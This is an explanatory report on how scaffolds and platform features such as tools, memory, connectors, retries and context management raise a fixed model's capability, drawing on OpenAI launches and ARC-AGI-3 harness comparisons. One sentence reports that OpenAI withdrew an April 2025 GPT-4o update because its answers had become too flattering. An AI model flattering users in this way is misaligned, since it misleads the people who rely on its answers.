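# Capability gains from AI platform features released without a new model

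## Models, the software around them, and releases that change only the software

An AI product such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, combines a trained model, which turns text into more text, with ordinary software that gives the model its input and acts on its output. A company can change either one. A new model takes months of training and is released with a new name, test scores and usually a safety report. The surrounding software changes far more often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record changes to the product in nearly every week from January to October 2026.

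In late 2022 ChatGPT could answer questions from its training data and do little else. By November 2026 it could run code, read a user's email, work on websites where the user had signed in, and pay for a hotel room once the user approved. Some of that growth came from better models and some from platform features, including web browsing, file search, memory, links to outside services, kits for building custom assistants, and directories where people find them. A company can add any of these features without changing the model.

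### Weights and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. To produce an answer, a computer splits the incoming text into short fragments called tokens, converts them into numbers, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not change the weights. In strict usage, a model is the network with a particular set of weights, so a new model means new weights, whatever the product is called.

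OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that launched the first outside tools for ChatGPT, points out that a language model learns only from its training data and can, out of the box, only "emit text". The text may contain instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

That process is the scaffold. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, calls the term fuzzy and uses it for code built around a model to extend what it can do. Code that works on the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples), normally doesn't count. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds in 2026, write that a scaffold typically manages tools, prompts, memory, the amount of text the model receives at once, written guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and steps in which the model criticises its own draft or several drafts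 go to a vote. "Harness" means the same thing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness.

An example shows how the scaffold and the model divide the work. Suppose a user who has given ChatGPT access to their email asks how much more they paid for electricity this winter than last. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a written description of each available tool, any stored notes about the user, and the question, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a line in an agreed format that names the mail-search tool and some search terms, then stops. The scaffold reads the line, checks that the user has allowed mail searches, runs the search, adds the bills it finds to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again.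 The model now writes a short program to add up the amounts. The scaffold runs the program in an isolated environment, appends the totals, and calls the model a third time. The model then outputs a sentence with the answer and no tool request, so the scaffold shows it to the user and ends the loop.

Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six parts, and this example uses all six. An observation interface turns the bills into text, a context manager selects what goes into the prompt, and a control loop determines whether to call the model again. An action interface converts a line of output into a real search. A store keeps files and progress, and a verification and governance layer checks permissions and catches errors. The model ran three times with identical weights, and only its input text differed. On a long task, that text eventually exceeds what the model can take in. The scaffold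 then performs compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary so that work can continue.

### What each kind of feature adds

Tools let the scaffold act on the model's output as well as display it. The 2023 code interpreter gave ChatGPT a Python environment that persisted throughout a conversation. Users could upload and download files, but the environment had no internet connection. The first browsing tool could fetch web pages but not submit forms, because OpenAI restricted it to web requests that only retrieve data.

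Retrieval selects passages from a collection too large to fit in the prompt. In the version that OpenAI released alongside plugins, software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the conversation.

Memory carries text from one conversation to the next. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 by letting users ask ChatGPT to remember details, and extended it to past chats in 2025. The saved text sits in a database, and the scaffold inserts the relevant parts into the prompt.

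A connector lets a model read from an outside service or act in it. In June 2025 OpenAI released connectors for Google Drive, Gmail, Outlook, GitHub and other services, at first for use in "deep research", a mode that writes long reports with citations. Customers could also build their own connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing a service's functions to a model. In March 2026 OpenAI added write actions to several connectors, and from June paying users could send an email from a chat.

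Agent builders let people without programming skills assemble a scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced custom versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and a choice of tools, and can connect to outside services. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Exploring GPTs* (2023) that he first took them for a fancy wrapper around standard GPT-4 with some prewritten prompts, but after more use began to think the combined features added up to something more. A 2026 feature goes further by letting the user demonstrate a task once on a Mac, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex then turns into a reusable skill.

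App stores add nothing to the thing on the shelf. A custom GPT works the same way the day before its listing and the day after. As OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* describes it, the store supplied search, categories, leaderboards, a review process and a plan to pay builders according to engagement, at a time when users had already made more than three million GPTs. What grows is the number of people who can find a given scaffold. (OpenAI has since reused the word "plugin". In 2023 it meant a single outside tool; since 2026 it has meant a package of instructions and connected apps, and the company plans to retire custom GPTs in its favour.)

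Some features change only what starts the loop. Scheduled tasks, available since January 2025, start a run at a chosen time. Since August 2026, a new Gmail message, a Slack post or a change to a GitHub project can also start one without the user typing anything.

### What counts as a feature launch

A feature launch is a product change that gives users or the model new tools, data, memory or permissions without changing the model's weights. A tidier sidebar doesn't qualify because it adds none of these, nor does the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, which was a new model with different weights.

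This report also distinguishes effective capability from access. Effective capability is what a model and its scaffold can achieve together within a stated budget of time and money. Access is the data, accounts and networks a deployed system can reach and the actions it can take. A code interpreter mainly raises effective capability, because the model can run code for calculations it used to get wrong. A connector to a bank account mainly widens access, because it gives the model the user's real transactions but doesn't improve its arithmetic.

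OpenAI keeps a second log for models, *Model Release Notes* (2026), but an entry there does not always mean that the weights changed. The log includes a January 2026 change to the default personality that consisted of a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and a May 2025 edit to GPT-4o's instructions about when to call the image tool. It also lists scheduled tasks, under the heading "Introducing GPT-4o with scheduled tasks". Borderline cases therefore need to be classified one at a time.

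Reasoning models generate working before they answer, and a setting controls how long that working can be. In September 2025 OpenAI gave paying users a choice of settings for GPT-5 and made the shorter "Standard" the default, where Plus subscribers had previously had "Extended". On 10 January 2026 it lowered Standard for GPT-5.2 and accidentally lowered Extended as well. It lowered Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. According to the log, someone who gave ChatGPT the same hard problem in December and again in late January was using the same model with less time to work. The new limits changed the model's effective capability, but users gained no tool, data source or permission, so this is a settings change and falls outside the definition of a feature launch.

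A company can also change a model without renaming it. Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI logged six updates to GPT-4o under the same name. One of them moved the end of its training data from November 2023 to June 2024, which requires new weights. OpenAI wrote that it would have liked to tell users exactly how the August 2024 update changed the responses, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem. It withdrew the April 2025 update after four days because the answers had become too flattering. Any update that changed the weights was strictly a new model, even though the menu in ChatGPT looked the same.

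A new name can also misleadingly suggest a new model. OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 with its own benchmark charts and menu entry, but said it used "the same underlying model as o3", designed to think longer. The case of GPT-6 Pro is less clear. OpenAI said on 7 October 2026 that the Pro option ran on GPT-6 Astra, and nine days later announced "updates to GPT-6 Pro model" that included several agents working on parts of a task in parallel. Parallel agents are part of the scaffolding, but the improved tool use in the same announcement could come from either the scaffolding or the model.

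Some products that look like features contain newly trained weights. ChatGPT agent gave users a remote browser, deep research, a command line and connectors, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of the product, calls it "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3". Similarly, for canvas, an editing pane that appeared beside the chat in October 2024, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to open the pane when appropriate and make targeted edits. Both were model releases with a feature attached, so any gains for users should be attributed to both the model and the feature. Study mode, released in July 2025, changed only the software. It consisted of custom system instructions, though OpenAI said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

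Outsiders build scaffolds on models they did not train. Gundlach and colleagues mention Cursor, a programming tool, and Harvey as companies that arguably do this for a particular task or industry. Guo and colleagues trace the first experimental demonstration to SWE-agent, a research project that improved results on a software repair test by redesigning the interface between model and computer without changing the model. Such a release meets the definition of a feature launch, but the model's developer has launched nothing and may not know that its model's effective capability has gone up.

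The hardest case to classify is a model trained inside its own scaffold. OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, as a variant of GPT-5 optimised for coding in Codex, and recommended it for Codex "or Codex-like environments". A successor two months later used compaction to keep working across several context windows, the stretches of text a model can handle at once. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic does something comparable by training its Claude models within its coding agent, Claude Code, though they call this speculation and their data cannot confirm it. Guo and colleagues see a general trend of planning, tool use and error recovery moving from the scaffold into the model's weights as the two develop together. The definition still works, since new weights count as a model release and a later change to the scaffold alone counts as a feature launch. But a scaffold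 change may improve the model trained in that scaffold much more than any other model, and testing that model in a different scaffold may understate its capabilities.

### Twelve launches, 2023 to 2026

Readers can check a series of OpenAI launches against the company's own account in its two logs. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so "none announced" in the last column does not establish that the model was unchanged, as the history of GPT-4o shows.

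| Date | Launch | What it added | New weights, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Browsing, code execution, third-party services | Unclear: OpenAI called each version an "experimental model" |
| 6 July 2023 | Code interpreter, beta for all Plus subscribers | Running code on uploaded files | None announced; the doubt about the March version remains |
| 6 November 2023 | Custom GPTs | Building an assistant from instructions, files and tools | None needed for GPTs, but ChatGPT Plus gained knowledge up to April 2023 the same day |
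| 10 January 2024 | GPT Store | Search, rankings and review for custom GPTs | None announced |
| 13 February 2024 | Memory, first test | Details kept from one chat to the next | None announced |
| 4 June 2025 | Connectors for deep research; custom connectors through MCP | Reading from work files, mail and calendars | None announced |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Acting in a remote browser, with a command line and connectors | Yes: a new model in the o3 family |
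| 18 December 2025 | App directory | One place to find apps; developers can submit their own | None announced |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Long tasks across apps and files, with finished documents as output | A new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began rolling out the same day |
| 25 August 2026 | Signed-in websites and app triggers in Work | Acting inside users' web accounts; starting when an app changes | None announced |
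| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer | No: they ran on GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September |
| 13 November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Paying for purchases after the user approves | None announced; Wallet extends the existing dots |

The date of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a later edition of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The Wallet entry comes from OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes.

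As far as these entries show, eight of the twelve launches ran on models that were already in the product. That proportion may not hold for launches in general, because the list favours prominent ones. The entries show more clearly that OpenAI gave the software more permission to act for users. In 2023 the browser could not fill in a form. In August 2026 ChatGPT Work could operate inside a user's account on some websites, asking for confirmation before a reservation or payment. By November a dot could complete the payment with a substitute card number, after the user had checked the merchant, the items and the total and approved with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI also replaced its models many times over this period, and better models presumably made it willing to grant some of these permissions. The dates alone cannot separate the effects of the software changes from those of the better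 models. Custom GPTs and ChatGPT Work each arrived on the same day as a change of model, so comparing the product before and after either launch would also mix the two effects.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold helped some models and hindered others, and that its effect also varied with the task. So no single number will describe how much launches that leave the weights unchanged add to capability.

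Changing a system's software also raises the question of who must reassess its safety. Company policies and laws each contain a reassessment trigger, a condition that requires a new safety assessment. A trigger that covers only new models doesn't apply to the launch of Wallet. It also may not apply to an outsider's scaffold, which the model's developer never released.

The third question is how to count releases. Anyone who measures the pace of AI deployment by version names will count o3-pro as a new model and the many versions of GPT-4o as a single model, and will leave out the arrival of memory, connectors and payments.

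## How tools, retrieval and memory raise what a fixed model can do

If the weights are fixed, a scaffold can improve results only by changing what the model receives, acting on what it outputs, or running it more often. For several of these changes, simple probability is enough to estimate how large the benefit will be and where it stops. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, because testers have run the same models on it with different scaffolds.

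### Code execution

A language model that multiplies two five-digit numbers without a tool has to write out the working as text. Long multiplication takes 25 single-digit products, followed by additions. If the model got each product right 99% of the time, it would get all 25 right in about 78% of attempts, before counting errors in the additions. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write the expression, and the processor calculates it exactly. But if the model writes a program for the wrong calculation, the interpreter will still run it.

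Programs also help with tasks unlike arithmetic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which the research scaffold PRO-LONG let GPT-6 Astra execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. A search program can try thousands of routes and keep track of them, which is hard to do in running text.

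Small models can use the same technique. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June 2026, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The team later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Contestants can train their models as well as build scaffolds for them, so we can't tell from that score how much writing and running code helped.

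### Retrieval

Some questions can't be answered by reasoning alone. If a model has never seen last winter's electricity bill, its chance of giving the right figure is close to zero. If a search finds the bill 90% of the time, and the model reads it correctly in 95% of those cases, the chance rises to a little over 85%. Retrieval adds much less when the model already knows the answer, and it can cause errors if the search returns the wrong year's bill and the model relies on it.

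A scaffold can also retrieve from the record of the task itself. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of an open-source kit for building agents, describes a scaffold that appends the new board to a log file after every move. The model then searches the log for the moments it needs. The post cites PRO-LONG research that found this method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores.

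ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about retrieval of outside facts. Its designers kept words, numbers and cultural symbols out of the games, so an encyclopedia would not help a player.

### Retained memory

Each call to a model starts with only the prompt. If the scaffold leaves earlier reasoning out of that prompt, the model has to redo it.

Suppose a game lasts 100 turns, and a model needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning to work out the rules and another 500 to choose each move. A model that works out the rules again every turn uses 550,000 tokens, while one that works them out once and keeps its conclusions uses 55,000. Starting over also reduces accuracy, because each new attempt at the rules is another chance to get them wrong, and a plan made on turn 30 is useless if the model infers different rules on turn 31.

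Retained text can also preserve a mistake. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did. It based its strategy for the second level on the same false theory and never recovered.

### Checking and retrying

Long tasks fail because the chance of an error grows with each step. A model with a 90% chance of getting each step right has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of completing a task that requires 20 correct steps.

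The scaffold can check every step and allow one retry. If the check is perfect and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance of finishing all 20 steps becomes 0.99^20, about 82%. A second retry would raise it to 98%. With one retry, the length of task that the model completes half the time rises from between six and seven steps to about 69, although the model is no better at any individual step.

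Neither assumption holds fully in practice. A model that misreads an instruction once will often misread it the same way again. If a retry succeeds only half the time, the success rate is 95% per step and falls to 36% for the whole task. If a retry always repeats the original error, the whole-task rate returns to 12%. The quality of the check matters just as much. With independent retries, a checker that misses half of all errors gives a success rate of 94.5% per step and 32% overall. A checker that catches every error but also rejects half of the correct steps gives the same 32%, provided the scaffold always accepts the second attempt. A checker that rejects half of all steps at random does not improve the success rate.

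Retrying therefore works best when something outside the model checks the result, such as a test suite that a program must pass. The failed attempt must also be reversible. A scaffold can discard a faulty draft of an email, but it can't take back an email it has already sent.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls repeated attempts at a task guided by a feedback signal a "refinement loop". ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best system of this kind on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark beat the best commercial model without a refinement loop. However, the system used a different model and cost $30 a task, compared with $2.20 for the commercial model.

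### Sampling and selection

A scaffold can also run the model several times on the same question and choose among the answers, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right and the runs are independent, eight runs will produce at least one right answer about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8).

The user still receives only one answer. A selector that picks at random from the eight is right 20% of the time, the same as a single run of the model. Reaching 83% requires a selector that recognises a right answer whenever there is one. Checking a mathematical proof by computer comes close to that, but choosing the best of eight marketing plans doesn't. When the answers are short, a scaffold can pick the most common one, which works if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one.

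Correlation between samples makes this calculation wrong too. A model that averages 20% might get half the questions right 40% of the time and the other half never. Eight samples would then include a right answer in about 49% of cases. In the extreme case, where the model always solves one question in five and never solves the rest, eight samples do no better than one.

Imperfect selection also limits what more sampling can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong answers, and a scaffold submits the first answer the checker accepts. If the model is right 20% of the time, the submitted answer is right about 66% of the time with eight samples, but only 71% with unlimited samples, because the checker keeps accepting wrong answers at the same rate. On a harder question, where the model is right 2% of the time, the limit is 17%. A checker that is good enough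 for easy questions can therefore still leave most submitted answers wrong on hard ones, where extra samples are most needed.

### Delegation

Suppose a question depends on ten reports of 100,000 tokens each, and the model's context window holds 200,000. A scaffold can give each report to a separate call of the same model, often called a subagent, and ask for a summary of 1,000 tokens. The main call then reads the ten summaries, which total 10,000 tokens. The model still processes a million tokens, and they still cost money, but no single call exceeds the context window and the ten subagents can run at the same time.

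The drawback is that the main call receives only the summaries. If the second report contradicts the ninth on a point that neither subagent included, no later step will catch the contradiction. Errors also accumulate across subagents as they do along a chain of steps. If each of ten summaries is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

Working scaffolds combine these mechanisms. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, deploy subagents and revise its own prompt mid-task. A gain from such a system comes from the combination, and measuring each component's contribution would take further runs with one component removed at a time.

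### The rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games and their scoring. Each game has a 64-by-64 grid, up to 16 colours and at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal to the player. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight.

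There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55 for its competition.

The score rewards completing levels in few actions. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model used, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and the final score is the average over all games. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, only moves in the game do, so a scaffold that lets the model rehearse its moves in code can raise the score without adding to the action count.

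The squaring exaggerates changes in efficiency. A model that finished every level would score 13.3% if it used about 2.7 times as many actions as the human baseline on each, and 38.3% if it used about 1.6 times as many. In practice, low scores also reflect unfinished levels.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds, the software around a model, for three public games, then tested those scaffolds on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with scaffolds mostly measured the human ingenuity that went into building them, so it at first allowed no special scaffolding in its official results. Official runs gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the best score at launch was 0.5%.

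### Discarded reasoning and rolling truncation

In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games to find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still scoring below 0.5%, and it attributed the failures to the models. It wrote that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. In a game based on reflection, the model identified the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

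OpenAI offered another explanation two months later in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the low score to two properties of the official scaffold.

The first was that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. On its next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. It had to interpret the game again from the beginning, as in the 550,000-token example above.

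The other property was rolling truncation, in which the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. In a long game, the model lost its early experiments, which were often the ones that had revealed the rules. It also spent much of each game with a nearly full context window, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

OpenAI reran the public games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with one setting that kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and another that used compaction to summarise old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester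 would score 48% on this set.

The fall in tokens is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. The model reasoned less before each action, as one would expect if it no longer had to rediscover the rules. If the settings had merely allowed longer reasoning, its output would have grown. However, the reported figures combine the two settings, so they do not show how much each contributed. The company was also testing its own product, on games that anyone can study in advance.

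Both settings were already in use in ChatGPT and Codex, so nothing changed for customers that day. Whether such a result adds capability or only reveals it is a separate question. The result suggests a different reading of the May diagnosis, since a model would be expected to notice the right idea and then lose it if the software erased its reasoning after each move. OpenAI reran only GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of GPT-5.5's failures caused by the scaffold remains unknown.

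The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes a reply from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet. He ruled out software written for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", and accepted this provided that testers reported the settings and the cost.

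### GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses, each at six reasoning-effort settings. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

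| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

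ARC Prize's summary compares the best score on each side, 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the scaffold, but those two runs used different effort settings. When both sides ran at maximum effort, the scaffold added 35.9 points and cut the cost by a third. At high effort, it added 45.1 points and cut the cost by more than half. Even with no reasoning effort, the model with the adapter scored 34 points above its best result on the standard setup.

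Sampling and delegation raise accuracy by using more computation, but here the setup with the better result also cost less. In the 167 cases across the public and semi-private sets where both setups solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. Even so, the cheapest run in the table cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each completed.

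Small differences within the table deserve little weight. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead of averaging several, so "low" effort may have scored worse than "none" on the standard setup by chance. The scores in the adapter column are also so close to the game's 100% maximum that they can't show whether one good scaffold is better than another.

ARC Prize decided to keep both setups because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models on the same interface and leaves each model to decide what is worth writing down. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should manage under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the context management its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer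 gets.

### The scaffold's effect beside that of new models

The next data point is GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model from November. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, gives it 100.00%. According to Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, the model scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup.

On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's successive models scored 0.2% in March, 0.4% in May, 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. New weights account for most of that rise if ARC Prize kept the setup essentially the same throughout, as its descriptions suggest. The score rose 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, more than the adapter added to either Astra model at its best standard setting. The November model then improved on GPT-6 Astra by less than 8 points, while the adapter added almost 30 points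 to the November model's score.

The two effects also overlap. ARC Prize said GPT-6 Astra's visible notes stood out for their precision and density. The model invented a shorthand for each game to record which cell controlled which mechanism and in what order to use them. Good notes can partly replace the hidden reasoning that the standard setup discards, so the new model made up for some of what its scaffold lacked. This may help explain its large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on this setup, though ARC Prize didn't test the idea separately.

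For the same reason, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement from 7.8% to 99.9% between model and scaffold. Changing the model first attributes 55 points to the model and 37 to the scaffold. Changing the scaffold first requires a semi-private score for GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter, which ARC Prize has not reported. If the adapter had nearly tripled the model's score, as it did on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22%. The scaffold would then account for 15 points and the model change for 77.

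Many reports didn't attempt the division. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% set one model's adapter score against another's standard score, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows a gap, of nearly 48 points, with Faisal giving scores of 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup at 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher score in ARC Prize's list. The choice of scaffold can therefore change which model ranks first.

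Even the standard setup may not have been the same for every company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, when the record was 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's later article says ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of the difference between those two scores came from the interfaces.

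### The Strands result for Opus 5

Strands Agents makes the largest claim for a scaffold on an unchanged model. It reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. The scaffold gave the model a command line, file tools and the searchable log described earlier. The model wrote 734 scripts during the test.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands Agents played 25 games, the size of the public set, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

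It is also unclear whether the public or the semi-private set is harder. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as intentionally easier, but ARC Prize, in its current testing policy, expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the paper's description.

The mismatch probably doesn't explain most of the gain. For submissions it verifies, ARC Prize considers scores on the two sets consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. If that held for Opus 5, its standard score on the public games would be at most about 45%, and the scaffold would still have added about 55 points. This is a rough bound, and a proper comparison would run Opus 5 with both scaffolds on the same games.

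The scaffold's generality is also doubtful. Its published code borrows its tools and working method from PRO-LONG, whose creators had helped ARC Prize probe this benchmark for weaknesses, although Strands Agents describes the scaffold as the same minimal software that developers use in production. TNW reports that a scaffold from Nvidia also took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Both results show that this model can play games like the public ones almost perfectly with code and a full record of past moves. It is harder to say how much the same software would help on an unfamiliar kind of task, because the Duke scaffold raised the score on one game from 0% to 97.1% and left another at zero.

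## How large the gains are

A 45-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a software repair test, because the tests measure different skills and a point may be much easier to gain on one than on the other. Some researchers therefore convert every gain into a common unit, the extra training that would have produced the same improvement. Others keep the model fixed, change its scaffold, and report the effect on accuracy, cost or ranking. In published comparisons, changing the scaffold has moved a model's score by as little as a fraction of a point and as much as nearly 48 points.

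### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) chose training compute as the common unit. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and models trained with more of it generally do better on a wide range of tests.

To apply the unit, take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio of the two:

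CEG = C′ / C

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on a test, and a new tool adds 7 points. The tool then improves the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5. More generally, if each r-fold increase in compute adds G points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of r^(g/G).

Davidson and colleagues used this arithmetic for a method of training a verifier, a model that grades proposed solutions to maths problems. The method added 8 points on a test where about 200 times as much compute had added 20, so the CEG was 200^(8/20), or about 8. They also applied the arithmetic to LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible actions and returns to the promising ones. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent on a question-answering test. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they estimated had used ten times as much compute,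 had added 15 points. That gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400, but it extrapolates far beyond the two data points it is based on, and they called the estimate very uncertain.

For most of their estimates, they looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it, which required no curve. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and some solved examples in its prompt outperformed the 175-billion-weight version without examples. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about 26 times the compute, and the CEG of adding examples was at least 26.

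### The estimates of 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives an example of each.

| Type | Example | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model taught to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; no clear gain on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
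| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | InstructGPT, trained further on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

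In a survey of enhancements to existing models, most improved performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would have. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey concluded that many more organisations could improve a frontier model this way than could afford to train one.

Much of that headline result, however, comes from enhancements that changed the model's weights. Toolformer, the verifier and InstructGPT all required fine-tuning, so none would count as a feature launch here. Only a few of the survey's CEG estimates are for enhancements that needed no training, such as solved examples, LATS, prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and more attempts. A small version of the programming model AlphaCode, given 1,000 times as many attempts at each problem, beat one trained with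 about 100 times the compute. Whether an enhancement needed training mattered more in 2023, when models often needed it to use a browser or calculator. Current models can already call tools, so a company can often add a new tool by describing it in the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues also ran no new experiments for the survey. They took each estimate from a single published paper, and they warned that people who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does well.

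### Why the number depends on the test and the curve

Toolformer shows how much the CEG depends on the task. With the same tools, the model had a CEG above 20 on factual questions but did not improve significantly on translation, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

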